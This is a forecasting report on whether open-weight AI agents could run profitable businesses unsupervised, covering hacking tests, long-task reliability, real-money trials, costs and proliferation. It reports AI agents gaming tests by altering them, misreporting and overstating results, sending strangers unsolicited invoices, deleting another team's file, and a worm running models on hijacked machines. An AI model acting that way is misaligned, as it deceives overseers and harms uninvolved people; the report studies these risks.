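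The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Actual costs may have differed, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosting companies.

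The lag has narrowed since 2025. AISI found in unpublished tests that open-weight models released between January and September of that year were 6 to 10 months behind at hacking.

### Later hacking results

Later in July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same 32-step network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most capable closed models did so in six and seven. Its runs therefore varied widely, and an operator who needs only one success may care more about the best run than the typical one. Kimi K3's weakness could again be a lack of skill, since The Decoder attributed its poor hacking results to possible gaps in its training data.

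Open-weight models seem to trail further in hacking than in other fields, even when the tasks aren't long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 on a version of the capability index built from hacking benchmarks. If open-weight models already trail by six to seven months on hacking in general, we can't attribute all of GLM-5.2's seven-month lag on the simulated network to the length of the attack.

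AISI's December tests, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Mythos 5, used three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi completed the 23-step attack on the easiest network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version in which the attacker starts outside the network, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model broke into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*).

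Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after. AISI concluded that the lag at hacking had stayed broadly the same. With only ten attempts per network, we can't be sure that the models are equal, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Still, this is one of the shortest lags on a long task so far. Raschka measured a shorter lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, but compared it only with public closed models, which excludes Mythos 5 because Anthropic restricts access to it. That choice, rather than the length of the tasks, may explain some of the difference.

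The best closed models have also improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to catch up with the current best closed models at some point in 2027. If they catch up late in 2027, the lag will have been about a year.

### How success falls with task length

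Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, looked at what happens to open-weight models as tasks get longer. They wrote 396 tasks, divided equally among software, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four bands by how long they would take a person. Ten models attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The researchers proposed four measures:

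- The reliability decay curve plots the chance that a model succeeds on every one of several attempts, for each band of task length.
- The variance amplification factor divides the variance of a model's results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones.
- The graceful degradation score gives partial credit. It adds up the weights of the subtasks that the agent completed, with the weights for each task summing to 1.
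- The meltdown onset point is the step at which an agent's use of tools becomes disorderly. The researchers calculate the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the last five actions that used tool i, and look for a rise above a set threshold.

The basic result is a fall in average success on a single attempt, from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. These are the four strongest models and the average of all ten, with the simpler scaffold:

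| Model | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Average of ten models | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on the shortest tasks but was at least 13 points behind the other three models on the longest. Short tests can evidently make unequal models look equal, and this could also happen when evaluators compare open-weight models with closed ones. But Khanal and colleagues tested no closed models, so their study can't show whether open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer.

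The type of work mattered more than its length. The partial-credit score for software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest, while the score for document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed as few as four actions from an agent, whereas software tasks that take a person equally long needed 15 to 25. An agent can read a long document in one step, so the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances the agent has to make a mistake.

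Two of the four measures add less information than they seem to. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is largest when a model succeeds half the time. A model whose success rate falls from 94% to 82% on longer tasks must therefore show more variance on them, and the formula roughly reproduces the published factors of about 2.4 to 2.6 for the best models. The meltdown measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks, which the researchers attribute to ambitious strategies that got out of control. But an agent can cross the meltdown threshold only by using at least four different tools in five consecutive actions, which may be normal on a complicated task.

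The second scaffold added a memory, which let the agent save notes and showed the model all of them at every step. It did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the two longer bands. The researchers count six models as worse off and four as unaffected, although two of the six lost only 0.03, as did one of the four. Kimi K2.5 lost the most, falling from 0.85 to 0.71.

This is good evidence against adding a simple notebook to an agent that doesn't need one, but weaker evidence about agents that run for weeks. Each run was limited to 70 steps and 120,000 tokens of input, and saving and rereading notes used up part of both. An agent on a month-long job will produce far more text than a model can read at once, so it needs some kind of memory, and developers have to work out which kind does the least harm.

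In *Staying on Task*, Nvidia researchers Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) isolated a simpler ability, repeating one easy operation without losing one's place. They gave eight open-weight models long lists of sums to calculate, identifiers to sort, keywords to look up and tables to rearrange. Seven of the models could handle every length tested, and their average accuracy fell by 63% as combined input and output grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens.

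DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best of the seven models, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 55%. At the greatest length, it completed 41 of 240 documents (17%) without error. Qwen3.5 122B completed 11, a smaller Qwen3.5 model completed two, and the other four models completed none. The models usually carried out the right operation. In the sorting task, they often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong items because they had lost track of which line they were on. Removing the line numbers cut accuracy on sorting and lookup by about two-thirds.

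These failures would make a bookkeeping agent useless if it worked through a ledger without writing code. But the researchers told the models not to reason before answering and gave them no tools, whereas a competent agent would write a short program to do the sums. They also left out closed models, which in trial runs often refused the task, stopped early or asked questions. The results are therefore more useful as a warning about how to design long jobs than as a measure of what open-weight agents can do.

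### Can cheap retries close the gap?

An operator could try to make up for a weaker model by running it many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network in one of ten runs, while the best closed models completed it in about 65% of runs. If each Kimi K3 run has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%, about the same as for one run of the best closed models. Whether repeated runs are worthwhile depends on price. One run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but less than two with GLM-5.2. The ten-run estimate is uncertain, though, because one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. Matching the best closed models could therefore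 take from two runs to more than 400.

A successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but only three in ten runs succeeded on the easiest of the new networks. If failed runs cost the same, each success there cost about $140 with the failures included.

A bigger problem is that agents tend to fail the same tasks every time, as Fithian found in METR's data. Khanal and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4o completed 61% of a shop's customer-service tasks on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for about 2% of tasks, but it did so for 25%. Running GLM-5.2 a hundred times, however cheaply, won't help if it stalls at step 11 because it lacks a skill.

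The formula also gives only the chance that a good result exists somewhere among the attempts. Someone still has to find it. This is easy in hacking, where the attacker either gets in or does not, and fairly easy in software that comes with good tests. Suppose instead that an agent succeeds 30% of the time and that the available check passes 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones. The share of passed results that are good is:

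(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but they don't raise this 66%. Checking its own work is unlikely to help an agent much on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America reports that models were weakest on these tasks in METR's latest update. Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to fool the check. In METR's 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1-0528 tried to cheat at least 15 times, although none of the attempts earned full marks. It usually wrote the expected answers directly into a program or altered the tests.

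Finally, some failures cannot be undone. AISI can reset a simulated network after each run, and its networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company that notices a failed attack may block the next one, and an agent that sends a customer the wrong goods or spends its budget on bad advertising can't start over. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of ending the whole effort. Ten attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would then produce a success 34% of the time, down from 65% if failures never ended the effort. The drop is smaller for a criminal who can move on to any of thousands of other victims, so retries help mass fraud more than they help a business with a reputation and a bank balance to protect.

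Retrying parts of a task works better than retrying the whole task. Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. They estimate this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% to 93%, its rate on the shortest tasks. But 93% is the chance of completing one short piece, so a job made of three pieces would succeed 0.93³ ≈ 80% of the time, the same as before. The gain comes from checking each piece and repeating those that fail. With a perfect check and one independent retry per piece, the same job would succeed more than 98% of the time.

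### Other kinds of work

None of these studies measures how far open-weight agents trail closed ones on long tasks outside software and hacking. AISI warns that its results support no conclusions about other abilities. Khanal and colleagues did test other work, and their three best models completed about 80% of web-research tasks and 84 to 94% of document tasks in the two longer bands. Without closed models for comparison, these rates don't show how far open-weight agents trail. The tasks also had answers that a program could mostly check, unlike negotiating with a supplier or deciding what to sell.

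On some work, there may be no lag to measure yet because no model is good enough. Epoch AI tested whether six models could take over 11 of its staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded "not yet", according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

A reasonable working estimate is that open-weight agents trail closed ones by four and a half to eight months on long software tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and horizons double every 3.6 months, as they have recently, an open-weight model of the same date would have a horizon of about 17 hours with the shorter lag and 9 hours with the longer one. Both exceed the 8 hours that the loose version requires, the second only narrowly. The strict version requires 80% success on 40-hour tasks, which an open-weight agent would reach four and a half to eight months after a closed one. A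 lag at the upper end of that range would also exceed the question's six-month limit, if that limit applied to long tasks rather than general ability.

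## Can agents set their own goals and earn their costs?

In the tests described so far, the agent is given specific tasks. The agent in the forecast gets only a broad instruction, such as to make money, and has to find its own tasks. Agents have become fairly good at running a business chosen for them, at least in simulation. But in two real-money trials in 2026 where agents could choose the business themselves, all 22 attempts lost money.

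An agent that starts from a broad instruction has to choose a target, make a plan, notice when the plan is failing, change course and know when to stop. It can choose something easy to build that nobody wants. It can plan sensibly and then lose track of the plan, because older text drops out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Failure can be hard to notice when the only sign is that no customers write. An agent that does notice may keep repeating what hasn't worked, or switch to something worse, such as fraud. If it never stops, it keeps spending money on a business that can't succeed.

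### Running a business that someone else has chosen

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation built by the AI safety start-up Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, move stock and set prices, while sales vary with season, weather and price. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model's score is its average final bank balance across five runs.

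In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had $8,314, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. Andon Labs estimates that Chinese models trail Western ones by about 111 days, so open-weight agents seem no further behind at running this business than in general ability. But that estimate leaves out models that lost money, and GLM-5.3 did no better than GLM-5.2. The best Chinese scores have been rising by $1,047 a month. At that rate, going from GLM-5.2's score to GPT-6 Astra's would take about seven months.

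According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, so even GPT-6 Astra ended with only about a quarter of that. The agent also doesn't have to make the hardest choices, because the instructions specify the kind of business, the location and the measure of success, and customers come without any advertising.

Agents have done worse at running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to people who asked. When an employee questioned the discounts, the agent accepted that they were a failing policy and said it would stop, but within days it was offering them again.

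The Wall Street Journal's newsroom tried a similar kiosk, with one agent to run it and another as its chief executive. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that journalists at the newsroom also talked the agent into giving away its entire stock. The same article describes another AI-run shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

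Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm, with human staff serving customers. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the café took $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000 in its first month or so. The agent competently arranged the electricity, a permit for outdoor seating and job advertisements, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the agent's losing track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window.

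Some of the café's losses were probably ordinary set-up costs. Forgotten orders also look fixable, since Vending-Bench 2 provides tools for notes and reminders, and the best models there keep working steadily all year. The discounts and giveaways are more worrying because real customers have a reason to keep looking for arguments that persuade the agent.

### Choosing a business from scratch

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial much closer to the forecast. Seven models each received $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments. Each had 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." One was Qwen 3.8, which Alibaba had promised to release with open weights.

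The agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 from their accounts, and running the models cost about $2,800.

Grok 4.5 chose to rewrite résumés because it reasoned that people pay for such help immediately. It collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from the programmers' forum Hacker News and wrote to them so often that one complained publicly of about three messages a day. Muse, a model from Meta, was idle for more than 40 hours in a row, which was more than half of the time available, though waiting can be sensible when an agent expects replies.

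Qwen 3.8 offered to audit public software projects. When its email providers blocked its messages, it began sending invoices instead, because the payments company Stripe would deliver them. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs then stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Qwen 3.8 had noticed a failure and changed course quickly, but it mistook a lack of interested customers for a problem with delivering email.

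Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* repeated the idea with newer models, all closed. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on November 30, 2026, and had 77 hours to run them without human help. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers could not get by asking a chatbot.

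| Model | Sales, five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that left its money in the bank would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which is best at business. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to sell more than one item. Its offerings included same-day printing of funeral programmes. Its five businesses made 11 sales and lost $1,013, so they needed about $92 more per sale to break even.

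These three-day trials are weak evidence about whether an agent could cover its costs over the 30 days that both versions of the forecast question allow, since most human founders would also lose money in their first three days. They are better evidence about the agents' choices, which were often poor in ways that more time wouldn't fix. The agent has to make those choices itself in the strict version, but a person makes them in the loose version, where the agent needs only real customers and the skills that Vending-Bench 2 measures.

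Agents have also been tested in longer open-ended trials, though the early results are now dated. In the AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, agents with their own computers and a shared chat work towards a common goal. In spring 2025, four agents were told to choose a charity and raise money for it, and they collected about $2,000 in a month. The public could watch the agents and talk to them, so the project's novelty probably accounts for much of the money.

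Instead of inventing a business, an agent could also take freelance jobs, where a client sets the goal. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 real projects in fields such as design, architecture and video, judging each result by whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. None of the agents used an open-weight model. Agents have improved so much since then that the figure is a poor guide to late 2026, but the test suits this forecast because it uses paid work and counts only what a client would accept.

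### Drift, cheating and false reports

An agent that runs for a month also has to keep the goal it started with. Goal drift is a gradual move away from the original instruction, as when the shop in *Project Vend* went back to giving discounts. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. They gave agents one goal, pressured them towards a competing one, and checked whether their trades still served the first. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Those models were closed and are now old. A run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, hundreds of times as many, and the best current models stay profitable throughout. This suggests that drift is a smaller problem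 than it was, at least when nobody is pressuring the agent towards another goal.

An agent that keeps its goal may still cheat, as DeepSeek-R1-0528 tried to do in METR's tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

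GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the four open-weight models, from developers including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more often, at 50.9% and 62.8%, so publishing the weights doesn't make a model cheat. The difference more likely comes from how much effort each developer puts into training its models not to cheat.

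The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even so, the gap between the best closed models and the open-weight ones looks real and would matter on a long task. If a month of work contained five situations as tempting as Gray Swan's, and the agent's behaviour in each were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 4% chance of cheating at least once, compared with 60% for the best open-weight model (1 − 0.834⁵).

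Agents can also give false accounts of their work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave two closed models an open-ended research task: to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

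An agent that overstates its results to its owner may also rely on the same false account when it decides what to do next, and then it won't notice that its plan has failed. This mistake is easier to catch when the goal is making money than when it is research, because the bank balance provides a check. But an agent can still distort the balance. The $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself, perhaps to test its payment page, would have looked like revenue to anyone who saw only the total. A forecast question should therefore count only income from people unconnected with the agent or its operator.

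### The break-even condition

Suppose each attempt at a job costs c and succeeds with probability p. On average, it takes 1/p attempts to get one success, so each success has to pay for c/p of attempts. If failures do no other harm, the agent breaks even when it earns c/p per success. If each failure also does damage worth d, such as a refund or the loss of an account, the damage adds up over the 1/p − 1 failures that accompany each success. The agent makes a profit only if its revenue per success, R, satisfies:

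R > c/p + d(1 − p)/p

In this example, an agent has a 50% time horizon of 8 hours, the loose version's threshold. Computing costs $5 for each hour the job would take a person, customers pay $30 for each such hour, and each failure does $50 of damage. The table shows the revenue the agent needs per success under Ord's half-life model of how success rates fall with task length, and under the variant in which some tasks are riskier than others.

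| Length of job | Price | Half-life model: success rate | Revenue needed | Varied risk: success rate | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $30 | 92% | $10 | 89% | $12 |
| 8 hours | $240 | 50% | $130 | 50% | $130 |
| 16 hours | $480 | 25% | $470 | 33% | $340 |
| 40 hours | $1,200 | 3% | $7,950 | 17% | $1,450 |

The agent makes a good profit on short jobs under either assumption. Under the half-life model it barely breaks even on 16-hour jobs, and it loses money on 40-hour jobs under both assumptions. The price of a job rises in proportion to its length, but the cost per success rises faster because the agent also fails more often on longer jobs. An agent trying to make money should therefore prefer many short jobs to a few long ones.

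Cheaper computing helps less than better reliability on the half-life model. Halving the cost of computing would lower the revenue needed for a 40-hour job from $7,950 to $4,750, whereas doubling the agent's horizon to 16 hours would lower it to about $1,360. If we ignore damage, and the customer pays w and the computing costs k for each hour of human work, the longest job on which the agent can break even is:

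- T50 × log₂(w/k) on the half-life model
- T50 × (w/k − 1) if risk varies between tasks

With the numbers above, these limits are 21 and 40 hours. If computing were ten times cheaper, they would be 47 and 472 hours. This difference matters because open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones. The second limit also assumes that each attempt is a new job for a new customer, since retrying a job the agent has already failed would help much less.

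The cost c includes checking the work as well as computing. If a person spends two hours at $30 an hour checking each 8-hour job, the checking costs $60, compared with $40 for computing. The agent also has to find customers, and agents in the real-money trials failed at this. None of Bottleneck Labs' agents got as far as delivering paid work, so their skill at the work hardly affected the results.

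Their computing also cost an average of $400 per agent for three days. At that rate, a 30-day run would cost about $4,000, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else. An agent using a cheap open-weight model could cost much less to run, but it would still need to make its first sale.

An agent whose jobs are profitable on average can also run out of money after a few early failures. One that starts with $300 and takes 8-hour jobs loses $90 on each failure, $40 in computing and $50 in damage. If the first three jobs fail, which happens one time in eight, it has $30 left and cannot afford a fourth attempt. Someone running a thousand such agents can restart those that run out of money. The forecast requires only a profit on average, which favours an operator with many agents.

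### Would competition remove the profit?

Readers of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* objected that even if an agent could earn its costs, it could not do so for long. One argued that labour has only relative value. In this reader's view, a large company can always add another worker for less than an independent agent needs to keep running, because the company can run the same open-weight model with cheaper computing, storage and electricity, and it already has customers.

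Under the break-even formula, an independent agent needs to earn $130 per successful 8-hour job, while a company whose computing costs 30% less needs $106. If competition pushes the price to between $106 and $130, the company can still make money but the independent agent cannot. Other commenters expected profit margins to narrow quickly as people copied whatever worked, and one doubted that the best models could earn enough to cover their high running costs. Price wars do break out in the Arena version of Vending-Bench 2, where several agents run machines at the same location.

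This is a good argument against a large, lasting population of honest, independent agents, but a weaker one against the forecast agent existing at all. Margins shrink only after many agents enter the market, and the first ones might be profitable for months. A 30-day run would be enough for either version of the question. The argument is stronger if closed agents saturate the market first, which is quite likely because closed models reach each level of ability some months earlier. One commenter suggested building a private AI system to take all the easy opportunities before criminals' agents could.

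The same commenter pointed out that legitimate businesses won't use up criminal opportunities, because they won't run scams however cheap their computing is. Crime also changes the formula, because the victims bear most of the damage from failed attempts. If a fraudulent message costs one cent and one in 10,000 succeeds, each success needs to bring in only $100 to cover the cost of the messages.

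Qwen 3.8's invoices give some idea of how close an agent may already be to this. They averaged $247, so two payments would have covered the average agent's computing bill. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them, so nobody knows how many people would have paid. But the email providers' blocks show that even a careless spammer has costs, since it has to keep replacing its accounts. Another commenter doubted that an independent agent could survive through crime, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies have advantages of scale in crime too. Even if that is right, such groups could use open-weight agents, which would count towards the forecast if they covered their costs.

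Some operators would accept a loss. A state or a terrorist group could even add money for greater effect, as the post points out. For such an operator, revenue only reduces the cost of the campaign. An agent that earned half its costs would fail both versions of the question but could still do a lot of harm, so a low probability for either version shouldn't reassure anyone who mainly worries about sabotage or disinformation.

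Finally, someone else may unknowingly pay for the computing. A commenter cited *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper that demonstrated in a laboratory how a worm could run open-weight models on the machines it had broken into. For such a worm, c is close to zero, and nearly any income is profit. Forecasters should decide in advance whether to count stolen computing at its market price. If they count it as free, a worm that earned a few dollars from its victims could meet the income condition without being a successful business.

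## How widely would such an agent spread?

Once a developer publishes the weights of a capable agent, thousands of people will probably download them within days. Far fewer will run the agent themselves, because the best open-weight models need servers that cost tens of thousands of dollars a month to rent. Whether the agent is "widely proliferated" therefore depends on whether the term means that many people have downloaded the weights, many parties have the means to run them, many agents are running, or many agents are running with nobody who supervises them and answers for what they do.

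### Four ways to count

Download counts are a poor guide to how much models are used. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same files inflate the counts, especially for small models. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). About half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

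The number of hosting companies gives a rough minimum for how many parties can run a large model. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*, the number of hosts selling through its marketplace grew from 78 to 131 in a year. Some could not serve the largest models, but the count leaves out companies, universities and governments that run models only for themselves.

OpenRouter's traffic also gives an idea of how many agents are running. The company classifies customers' access keys by seven signals, such as how often they use tools. Keys that behaved like agents sent 79% of all tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, and the median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds. An agent that kept up this pace would use about 6 billion tokens a week. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November,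 so its agentic traffic was equivalent to roughly 32,000 agents working nonstop. The real number of agents is probably much higher, since most are idle much of the time. But OpenRouter points out that a person may be watching any of them closely.

Nobody counts agents that have no responsible operator. The nearest evidence comes from security companies, which have scanned the internet for publicly reachable copies of the open-source assistant OpenClaw. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on January 31, 2026, and longform.social reports that Censys confirmed 63,070 two months later. SecurityScorecard, using a different method, counted more than 135,000 in February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). Most of the copies in Censys' first scan still asked for an access token, so they had owners, who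 had been careless. More worryingly, attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 copies through a single flaw, according to ClawSpiral's *OpenClaw's Security Crisis* (2026). The attacker would then control the agent while its owner kept paying to run it.

### What a model of Kimi K3's size needs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page explains that it stores them in a four-bit format. Four bits are half a byte, so the weights take up about:

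2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes (TB)

The actual files are slightly larger, at 1.56 TB, according to the hosting company Featherless. This is partly because the format adds a shared scaling factor to each block of 32 numbers, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per parameter and the calculated total to 1.49 TB.

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and activates 16 of them for each token. This saves a lot of calculation but no memory, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be loaded. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out computing power, puts the practical minimum at about 2 TB of memory. The table shows how many chips that takes.

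| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| B300 (data centre) | 288 GB | 7 |
| B200 (data centre) | 192 GB | 11 |
| H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 25 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 32 GB | 63 |

Data-centre chips usually come in servers of eight, so one B300 server is enough. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a company serving many customers, according to the cloud company Northflank.

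Buying the hardware is expensive. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives prices of $25,000 or more for an H100 and about $2,000 for a top gaming card. Twenty-five H100s would cost at least $625,000. Sixty-three gaming cards would cost about $126,000, but the model would run slowly because data moves slowly between them.

Renting makes the model available to many more people. Vast.ai's *Kimi K3* page offers suitable chips on demand. If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $28,800 for 30 days. At $3 an hour, it costs $17,280. Many medium-sized companies and criminal groups could afford this, but few hobbyists could.

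Most people would pay a host for each token instead. In November, the average price paid through agentic keys on OpenRouter was $0.12 per million tokens. At that price, an agent running continuously at the pace described above would cost about $3,150 for 30 days, not far from the $4,000 implied by Bottleneck Labs' trial. A private server at $5 per chip-hour would then save money only for someone running at least ten such agents, assuming it could keep up with them all. The break-even number is lower for Kimi K3, which costs more than the average model on OpenRouter. People with fewer agents might still choose a server to hide their activity from a host.

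A patient operator can save money by keeping the weights in a server's ordinary memory. Generating each token means reading about 52 GB of active parameters, and this memory can deliver roughly 500 GB a second, which limits the model to about ten tokens a second. That is too slow for most businesses, but it might suit someone who can leave an agent running overnight.

### Smaller models on gaming cards

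Models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card could spread much further. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, released almost eight months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag on real work might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

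The one-year figure probably no longer holds for agents. In a talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. By CAISI's estimate, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025, so if Osman is right, that level will reach a gaming card around the end of 2027, two years after the closed model. Osman promotes local AI, so the prediction is unlikely to be deliberately pessimistic. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) also reported that the biggest open-weight advances of spring 2026 were all in models too large for consumer cards, while those that fitted had improved only slightly.

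Tunguz, an investor, is more optimistic. He says a laptop can match a frontier model within three or four months and a phone can match it within 23 months. But the phone comparison is with GPT-4o and relies on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that predates AI agents, so it is weak evidence about work that takes days.

Memory is part of the reason agents are harder to shrink. At four bits per parameter, a 32 GB card could hold at most 64 billion parameters, and an agent with a long history needs some of that space for its text. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B, new on OpenRouter in December 2026, would take about 17.5 GB and leave reasonable room, but that doesn't show it can work reliably for days. A fair guess is that agents on gaming cards will lag the frontier by one to two years. Such an agent would miss the strict version's six-month limit, and most likely the loose version's twelve-month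 limit as well, but it would be the hardest kind to control.

### How people use open-weight models now

Open-weight models now process most of the tokens on some platforms where developers choose between models. On OpenRouter, their share of tokens rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that their share was 56% in August on a similar service run by Vercel, a web-hosting company. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that models from Chinese developers accounted for 83% of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter.

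These platforms are not typical of the whole market, because they attract customers who switch models to save money and their data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models had about a third of all use but 4% of the revenue. Even on OpenRouter, closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending.

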